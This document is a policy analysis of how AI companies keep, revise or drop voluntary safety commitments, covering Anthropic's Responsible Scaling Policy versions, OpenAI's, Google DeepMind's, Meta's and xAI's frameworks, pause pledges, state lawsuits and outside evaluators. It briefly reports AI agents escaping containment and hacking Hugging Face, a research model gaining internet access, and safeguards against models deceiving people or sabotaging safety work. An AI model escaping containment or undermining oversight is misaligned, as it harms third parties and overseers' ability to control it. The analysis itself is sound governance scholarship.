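The table applies the method to ten promises, using ratings from 1 (low) to 3 (high). These ratings only illustrate the calculation, because anyone who knows the scores can't rate the promises fairly.

| Promise | Cost | Vagueness | Visibility | Companies that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report capabilities | 1 | 1 | 3 | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Join an information-sharing forum | 1 | 1 | 3 | 16 of 16 (100%) |
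| Label AI images | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Reward people who find flaws | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Publish tests for severe risks | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Red-team every listed risk | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Share information with government | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Run an insider threat programme | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 15 (7%) |
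| Help citizens understand AI | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 of 16 (0%) |

The image-label row leaves out eight companies that earned points by default, and the insider-threat row leaves out Palantir for the same reason. The rewards row counts a company if it met either of the two indicators.

A rank correlation measures how closely the order of the promises by rating matches their order by compliance. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The first column of figures below uses the published scores. The second gives Microsoft and OpenAI the point for the promise to help citizens, because of their $2 million fund. The third leaves that promise out.

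| Rating | Published scores | Microsoft and OpenAI credited | Citizens promise left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | −0.51 | −0.73 | −0.91 |
| Vagueness | −0.66 | −0.59 | −0.56 |
| Visibility | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

With the published scores, vagueness seems to matter more than cost. Changing two judgements about one promise reverses the order, and removing that promise makes cost look overwhelmingly important. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a $2 million education fund counts as helping citizens understand AI. With only ten promises, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.65, in either direction, roughly one time in twenty.

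### Why a firm answer is out of reach

The biggest obstacle is that costly promises are often hard for outsiders to check. In the illustration, the correlation between cost and visibility is −0.91. Three of the four most expensive promises concern what happens inside a company or between it and the government, where outsiders see little. A company that scores badly on these promises may be breaking them to save money or keeping them in private. The ratings can't separate these two explanations, because none of the ten promises is both cheap and hidden, or both very costly and fully public.

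Using all 30 indicators would help less than it seems, because many of them are related. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic account for both the information sharing with government and the full red-teaming, so these results are closer to one piece of evidence about two unusually active companies than to two independent findings about promises. All 30 indicators also come from just eight commitments, and the same team chose the standards for each.

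The burden of a promise also differs between companies. A promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly doesn't develop models, and Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to each company or its role in the industry. Chayes and Chayes similarly argued that if breaches of a treaty are widespread, the original bargain probably did not reflect the interests of those living under it. A company that ignores a promise unsuited to its business may not be seeking an advantage over others.

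Researchers could partly address this by rating how much each promise demands of each company. They could then check whether the same company keeps its less demanding promises more often than its more demanding ones, which would control for some companies being more careful than others overall. An auditor with access to internal records could also check promises that outsiders can't verify.

The test would still leave out the pause pledge, which may be the costliest promise, because it is part of the Seoul commitments. Several companies have since weakened or dropped their pause pledges, and a count of breaches would also leave out those changes.

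## When a company rewrites its own promise

A company that finds a promise too burdensome can change it instead of breaking it. Anyone judging how well companies keep their promises therefore has to decide how to count such changes.

### Breach, escape, withdrawal and revision

Suppose a company has promised to halt any model that reaches a certain threshold, and a model reaches it. Releasing the model anyway would be a breach, but the company can also avoid the halt without a breach. It might use an escape clause, a term in the promise that allows an exception in stated circumstances. It might withdraw, which ends both its obligations and its standing as a signatory. Or it might revise the promise, which changes the terms while the company remains a signatory.

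An escape clause states in advance when the promise will stop applying, so outsiders can ask whether those circumstances exist. A company can revise its promise under any circumstances, so revision is usually the easiest way to escape the promise while keeping the credit for having signed it.

The Seoul text allows signatories to change their approach if they explain the change publicly and still manage their risks effectively. A revision should therefore count as non-compliance if the company doesn't explain it publicly, or if the new terms no longer manage the risks that the old ones did. Timing should matter too, although the text doesn't mention it. Once a model has reached the threshold, the company is already obliged to halt, and changing the rule then is hard to distinguish from breaking it.

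### Small changes at Anthropic

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a safety framework. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter ones for more capable models. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

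This pledge always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did this, it would also have to press the US government to regulate.

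In the same month, Anthropic admitted four lapses in following the 2023 policy, all of which it thought posed minimal risk. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the interval to six months. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required, and the new policy dropped the numerical margin. Anthropic argued that three months had led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet predict margins reliably. Both reasons are plausible, but a company can also build a good compliance record by loosening each rule it has trouble keeping.

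Anthropic made two more revisions in 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard. Anthropic said the employees able to steal a model were too few to affect the risk much. Stelling and colleagues still warn that outsiders most need to be able to tell whether a company is applying what it has learned or weakening its commitments when the changes come close to a major release.

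### What version 3.0 took out

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the policy's next threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling out that it had with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". On 24 February it replaced the whole policy, including that threshold.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Halting | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready, with an escape clause | No general promise to pause |
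| Next threshold for AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | A model that could fit two years of AI progress into one |
| Duty at that threshold | Show that the company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Pursue its own safety goals and publish the results; the stronger showing is only a recommendation to the industry |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the industry |
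| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Regular reports on overall risk, and a public list of safety goals |

Anthropic had not declared any model over the old research threshold, so it had no obligations under that rule when it made the change. Crossing the threshold would have required a safety argument, not necessarily a halt. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for new models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Still, the company replaced the old rule when it was about to become much more demanding.

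Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains what is left of the pause pledge in an appendix on competitors. The remaining pledge applies to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
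| Strong evidence shows that every competitor at or near this level can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| At least one competitor at or near this level cannot make that argument, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's promise to halt applies when no rival is close, which is usually when a halt would hurt the company least, but not when a careless rival could take the lead, which is when a halt would hurt it most. Matching careful rivals could be expensive, but Anthropic would need strong evidence about all of them, and it admits it will often lack enough information. In the appendix, Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if doing so costs no more than it cost the rival, though not necessarily to delaying anything.

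The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. In it, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. A company can keep that promise by considering a pause and deciding against it. When Anthropic first added language on this point in April, it called the addition a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy.

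Other changes since February strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it cut guaranteed access to the fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It also specified that steady overall progress would not cross the research threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress doesn't show.

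### Would pausing alone make things worse?

Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

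A simple calculation shows how large an effect this argument requires. Suppose four developers each carry an independent 5 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 18.5 percent. If one stops completely and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 14.3 percent. The pause would leave the world worse off only if it raised each of the other three developers' risk above about 6.6 percent, an increase of roughly a third. That could happen if the others depended heavily on the missing company's safety research or example. But that is a large increase, and a pause of a few weeks would probably affect them much less than a permanent exit.

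The other reason Williams and Freund report is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had reached a high threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive to find that it hadn't. Any pledge has this weakness when the same company sets the threshold, runs the tests and pays for the result. Removing the pause is one remedy. Another would be to let an outsider decide whether a model has reached the threshold, which would not weaken the promise.

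The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was much harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he objects that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon" when making important decisions. By the definitions above, Anthropic revised its promise rather than breaching it, but that doesn't fully answer the complaint. A promise is useful because others can plan around it, and they lose that benefit whether the company breaks the promise or amends it. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people think the pledge was more binding than it was, despite the escape clause.

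Williams and Freund were giving their own views, not the Centre's. They disliked the new policy at first but later saw it more positively. They still expect that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse. They weigh these concerns against the new risk reports, which also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, and the fact that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards.

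They compare three options. Anthropic could keep the pledge and pause, which it thinks would make it lose its place at the frontier. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own model added little to the danger. Or it could drop the pledge openly, which they prefer. But version 3.0 doesn't remove the temptation, because Anthropic can still justify going ahead by comparing its risks with those of its competitors, although its board and the trust must then approve the report. As a fourth option, Anthropic could have left the pledge in place until a rival forced it to choose, which none had yet done.

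They worry less than others partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If they were right, the 2023 pledge required a lot on paper but would have changed little in practice, and dropping it reduced public safety less than it seemed to. In that case, the pledge had also earned the company more trust than it deserved for over two years.

Williams and Freund also argued that a company with a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction by asking, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for the government to have the power to block releases that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. This makes its stated reason more believable, because a company that only wanted an excuse would be unlikely to ask for a law that could stop its own releases. A leading company might still gain from rules that also slow its rivals.

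### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI had tied its safeguards to rivals' behaviour ten months earlier, in April 2025. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk once safeguards were in place. The April 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

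In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development, or take other protective steps, if a model became too capable for its safeguards. This wording already allowed the company to respond without pausing. From February 2025, its adoption of the framework's measures could also depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month called for the company to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level and could not be made safer.

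In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause on their own, in some cases citing competitors. The index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The finding covers changes of different sizes, from Anthropic removing a general promise to OpenAI adding an exception. In its main recommendations, the institute asks only Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their changes to the pause. It also credits Meta's newer framework with describing risks in more detail, so a company can improve one part of its framework while weakening another.

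A promise can depend on what rivals do without being shallow. If AI companies could see one another's safeguards, a company's threat to relax its own might deter the others from cheating, as the threat of higher tariffs does in the tariff model.

Suppose two companies would both accept strict safeguards if the other did. The outcome depends on where they start. If both start strict and promise to relax only after the other does, both stay strict. If both start with weaker safeguards and promise to tighten only after seeing proof that the other has, neither tightens. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 switched Anthropic's future safeguards from the first approach to the second. Under the old policy, the company would start at a high level and might come down, while under the new one it starts lower and goes up if others do or if it has a clear lead. OpenAI's clause still starts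 from the stricter position.

Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could cause standards to fall collectively. Suppose two companies are at 8 on a protection scale from 0 to 10, and a third releases a dangerous model at 3. A rule that only requires staying above the third company would allow the other two to drop to 4. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should limit such a fall, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

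### Changes without an explanation

xAI's revisions attracted less attention than Anthropic's, but they fit the Seoul text less well. Besides the emergency shutdown that went from "would" to "may", Stelling and colleagues found several similar changes between the February and August 2025 versions of its framework. In February xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In August it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. It had also said it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, and this too became something it "may" do.

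Stelling and colleagues say that some companies weakened terms like these without clear justification, whereas Anthropic published its reasoning at length. xAI's small changes therefore look worse than Anthropic's large one when judged by public explanation. xAI had used its February draft to meet the Seoul deadline, so it would be odd to count the draft as a commitment then and not afterwards, though xAI could reply that it was only a draft and that the company was completing a promise rather than revising one.

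It is less clear whether Anthropic passes the other part of the Seoul test. Its risk reports give the public more information than before, and its existing safeguards remain. But outside the two situations in its appendix, Anthropic no longer makes the pause pledge called for in the Seoul commitments, and that omission is a fairly strong case for non-compliance. A signatory could answer that risk reports are another way of managing the same risk, but this seems weak, since a company can report that the risk is too high and still continue.

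### Restraint that nobody had promised

If companies only ever did what was cheap, they would not have held back their own products in 2026. Several did, at some cost.

In April Anthropic limited its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run. No pledge seems to have required the restriction. The company's policy had no threshold for hacking, and version 3.0 had removed the references to hacking. The Seoul pause pledge relies on each company's own thresholds, so it didn't apply either. The White House promises cover testing a model's hacking abilities but not what to do about the results.

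Anthropic had other reasons to be careful, since attacks using its model could have led to lawsuits, lost customers or government action. In June the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of a successor, Claude Fable 5, within days of its release. Because that suspension was not voluntary, it is not evidence for or against Anthropic's own restraint.

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice. In August, Axios reported that the company was pausing some reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks. The headline, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, suggests that the existing rules did not settle what to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The reported trigger was an incident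 rather than a threshold in OpenAI's framework, so the framework probably did not require this pause. Stopping to fix a containment failure also protects the company.

Anthropic's steps in November are the best evidence so far of a company holding back to its own disadvantage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident or security concern prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If the gap is three months, a six-week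 delay uses up almost half of it.

The company also held back some finished models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were good enough. It had also limited staff use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

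Anthropic's policy may have required a small part of this. In it, Anthropic promises classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first ones. But Amodei complained that the classifiers fell short of what more capable models need, which is a higher standard. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone, and nothing in version 3.4 clearly required the training delay it undertook alone in November.

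It is harder to say how much the company gave up. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Those people would otherwise have been building products. Yet the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One day's price can reflect many things, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. Critics had also been pressing the company hard, and more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day of its stock market debut.

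Amodei's proposals for legislation include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, roughly a sixth to a quarter of what it wants for everyone. This is roughly what one would expect in a mixed-motive game, where a company will give up more if its rivals have to do the same. The Future of Life Institute found a similar pattern earlier in the year. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, but they would use it only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under terms that others could verify.

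Amodei also writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. A list of sacrifices has the same flaw as a list of kept promises, because it leaves out the times the company could have held back but went ahead.

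### Learning, or the price of the promise?

Some of the revisions look like honest learning. Anthropic reported its own lapses when it could have stayed quiet, and it explained most of its changes. The public safety goals in its new policy are not binding, but it has met several of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months before the target date. It had only "moderate confidence" of success when it set that goal, so the goal was not simply an easy one.

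Learning alone, though, should lead companies to tighten rules that prove too weak about as often as they loosen rules that prove too strict. At Anthropic, whether a rule was tightened or loosened depended largely on how much it would burden the company. Anthropic added reports, goals and oversight, but made the pause, the strongest security and the next research threshold less demanding. In 2024 and 2025 it had also added thresholds, but for abilities it thought its models did not yet have. It replaced the AI research threshold just as it was struggling to rule out that a model had reached that threshold. Downs and colleagues described the same kind of strain on the ABM Treaty, which became more restrictive in effect as missile defence became practical.

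The two explanations are compatible, because much of what Anthropic says it learned is that it could not sustain a deep promise that did not bind its rivals. This is close to the depth argument. But the evidence comes from one company, and the changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are less well explained.

The pauses of 2026 suggest that companies will sometimes make sacrifices without being forced to, but they don't show that a company would keep a deep promise. In each case the company chose when to stop and could start again at any time, and the known pauses in training lasted weeks. Anthropic has said that it may extend its current delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January 2027. Extending it while a rival pulls ahead would be much stronger evidence that Anthropic would keep a deep promise than anything it has done so far.

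## What happens to a company that breaks its word?

Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments include a penalty, but others can still punish a company that breaks its promises. Staff can resign, customers and investors can take their money elsewhere, and governments can sue. The more a promise requires a company to change its behavior, the heavier the punishment needed to make the company keep it, so the severity of these punishments limits how much a company can credibly promise.

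| Who imposes the cost | What they can do | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Resign or turn down job offers | Senior safety researchers have left OpenAI |
| Customers | Buy from a rival | Anthropic's sales soared after it dropped its general promise to pause |
| Investors | Sell or refuse to invest | One large investor paid OpenAI to remove a limit on itself |
| Consumer-protection authorities | Sue over misleading statements | Nine US states have sued OpenAI, and a federal agency is investigating |
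| Authorities enforcing AI laws | Fine a company that violates its own safety framework | A watchdog has accused OpenAI of a violation in California, which OpenAI disputes |

### Staff, customers and investors

OpenAI seems to have broken an unusually precise promise that was separate from both sets of commitments. It publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping very capable AI from turning against people. The team got only 1 to 2 percent, largely on the company's oldest chips, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, which relies here on reporting by the New Yorker. OpenAI later dissolved the team. Its head, Jan Leike, left in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

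Losing a leading researcher hurts a company, but staff can also use their power to protect its leaders. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman after concluding that he had not been candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was chief executive again four days later. They may have had many reasons, including the value of their shares, so the threat tells us little about their views on safety.

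Investors haven't reliably held companies to their word either. OpenAI had publicly limited its investors' returns to a hundred times what they put in. When SoftBank invested $40 billion, it made $20 billion of that conditional on OpenAI lifting the cap, and OpenAI did so in October 2025. But investors don't always object to restraint, since Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its six-week training delay.

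Signs that customers punish a company for breaking its word are hard to find. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Sales might have grown faster if it had kept the promise, but any loss was too small to notice. Most customers probably choose a model for what it can do and never read the safety framework.

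Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Google, for example, named the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro when an open letter from British parliamentarians was about to come out. This was a small concession, though. Concern for reputation seems to be enough to make a company publish a document, but there is much less evidence that it could make one give up a product.

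### How a promise becomes a legal liability

US law doesn't generally require companies to keep voluntary promises to the public, but it does forbid them to deceive consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal rule, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. In Florida, according to the Florida Attorney General, a practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and leave that person worse off. To use such a law against a company that broke a safety promise, a state would roughly have to show that:

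1. The company made the promise, or a claim based on it, to consumers.
2. The statement was likely to mislead a reasonable person, for instance because the company wasn't doing the testing it described.
3. This mattered to consumers, who were worse off as a result.

All three are difficult for the White House and Seoul commitments. The companies made them to governments, although many repeated them on their websites. A statement of intent isn't false just because the company's plans later change, whereas "we test every major model" is either true or false. Courts also tend to dismiss very general boasts, such as being dedicated to safety, as "puffery" that no reasonable person would rely on. Few people choose a chatbot because its maker promised to test whether it could help with biological weapons.

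Companies can face legal action over clearer promises, such as those about privacy. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the company settled by accepting a binding order about its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order, not for breaking the original promises.

Deception law has an advantage over the other consequences because it punishes the broken promise itself. A company that makes a promise therefore takes on a legal risk it wouldn't otherwise have. It can reduce that risk by changing its public statement before it changes what it does, or by keeping the statement vague from the start.

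### What the cases of 2026 test

In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers, according to the Axios article *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). The subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, cover documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a summary of the article, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). With those documents, the agency could compare what each company told customers with what it did, as a deception case requires. But a subpoena is only a way to gather evidence, and the reported topics don't specifically include the White House or Seoul commitments.

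The states have gone further and sued OpenAI, Florida in June and eight more on 14 October. They accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and say that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls and other protections for young users. Some of the states also want to limit the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. If a court agreed, it would be imposing something like the pause pledge under consumer law.

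Florida's case comes closest to testing a safety commitment. The complaint cites the 20 percent pledge and alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of GPT-4o testing into one week to launch before Google, even though OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extensive evaluation. But these allegations are background, and the complaint's deception section lists more general claims OpenAI made to consumers, such as that ChatGPT is safe and goes through "adequate safety testing".

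If Florida wins its claim about testing, companies will have to be more careful about saying that they test their models. But the court could rule for Florida without deciding whether a pledge to a government is also a promise to consumers. OpenAI could instead win because "adequate" is too vague to be false, which would leave the court with no ruling on the more specific promises.

The possible penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The maximum would be $120,000 if a court counted a dozen misleading statements as a dozen violations, but $10 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million users. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida.

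Cases against Meta suggest that companies can be made to pay large sums. The states suing OpenAI are following a strategy that won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Meta also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, as Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. But officials in those cases could point to harm to children, and nobody is so visibly hurt when a company publishes a model card late or skips a test for a danger that hasn't materialised.

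### Laws that build on safety frameworks

Several governments have now written the safety framework into law. They differ most in who decides what it must contain.

| Law | Who must write a framework | Who decides its content | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | The company, on topics set by the law | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
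| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Mostly the company | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Mostly the company | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable models that sign the code | The company, within criteria set by the code | Fines under the Act of up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

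California's law is the model for the other two states. SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the California Legislature's summary. A company that fails to comply with its own framework can be fined under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, but only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine. Whistleblowers can sue a company that retaliates against them, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

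*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise, and lets the government check what they claim. According to the report, SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. New York's law gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers, a financial news service. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

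The EU gives companies less discretion. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. Developers that sign the code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and show its compliance some other way.

The American fines are tiny next to a leading developer's revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in about $185 million a day, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company its law covers, one with $500 million in revenue. The EU's maximum is much larger, at 3 percent of annual revenue. For Anthropic that would be about $2 billion, since its third-quarter rate amounts to $68 billion a year.

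Suppose that keeping a promise delays a model by six weeks and costs Anthropic just 1 percent of its revenue in that time, or about $78 million. The company would save money by breaking the promise unless it expected at least 78 maximum fines. It could face that many, because what counts as a violation is still legally unclear, as Stelling and colleagues note. If each day counted as a separate violation, the fines would match the savings after 78 days. A lawsuit would also bring legal costs and bad publicity, but the fine for a single violation would be far too small to deter a profitable breach.

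### The first accusation in California

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that, because of this rating, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them.

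OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, which the company believed it couldn't do. OpenAI admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, thought the wording was clear. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

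Chayes and Chayes might call this a typical compliance dispute, since both sides are arguing over an unclear rule. But OpenAI wrote the rule, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. If a company can use its own unclear drafting as a defence, a fine for violating the framework gives it little reason to write more clearly.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said companies must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice and be honest about it, and they can change the plan as needed. So even under the law, a company can avoid breaking a demanding promise by revising it.

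SB 53 also didn't cover one of the year's most serious incidents. OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but California said the incident didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it may have violated older consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026).

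### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR employees much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators can publish independently within agreed limits, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

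This is close to what the managerial school recommended. Evaluators can notice an unclear rule or a missed test and ask the company to explain or fix it before anyone goes to court. They also address the biggest weakness of the White House scores, which was that they depended on what companies chose to publish.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. But bank examiners represent a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said more generally that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own, and that companies must also be required to fix the problems testers find (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

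The evaluators' effect depends on what other people do with their findings. Suppose evaluators raise the chance that a breach is discovered from 20 to 80 percent. If the only consequence is a $1 million fine, the expected cost rises from $200,000 to $800,000, which a large company would barely notice. If the breach would also cost the company $100 million in lost staff and customers, the expected cost rises from about $20 million to about $81 million.

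The evaluators could also make the state laws more effective. If METR reported that Anthropic had departed from its own framework, California's Attorney General would have evidence that is otherwise very hard to get. Monitoring and punishment would then support each other, much as inspections and detention in port did for oil tankers.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring helps even when penalties are weak. Chemical companies in the Responsible Care programme polluted less than non-members once it required outside audits. But all members had to accept an auditor, whereas most AI companies have not invited evaluators in. OpenAI has backed a bill in the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, that would require frontier developers to let evaluators in.

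### Do penalties make companies promise less?

Fining companies for breaking their promises may lead them to promise less. California's law is a clear example, because it fines companies for falling short of standards they set themselves. Suppose one company promises to test each model for twelve weeks but tests for only ten, while another promises four weeks and keeps its word. Only the first has violated its framework, although it tests for two and a half times as long. Its cheapest way to avoid a fine next time is to promise less testing.

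Some evidence suggests that companies want to avoid this kind of risk. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the changes included cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, exempting misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and letting companies keep some risk assessments of their internal models out of public view. This fits the view of Downs and colleagues that parties prefer penalties weak enough to let them cheat when they really want to.

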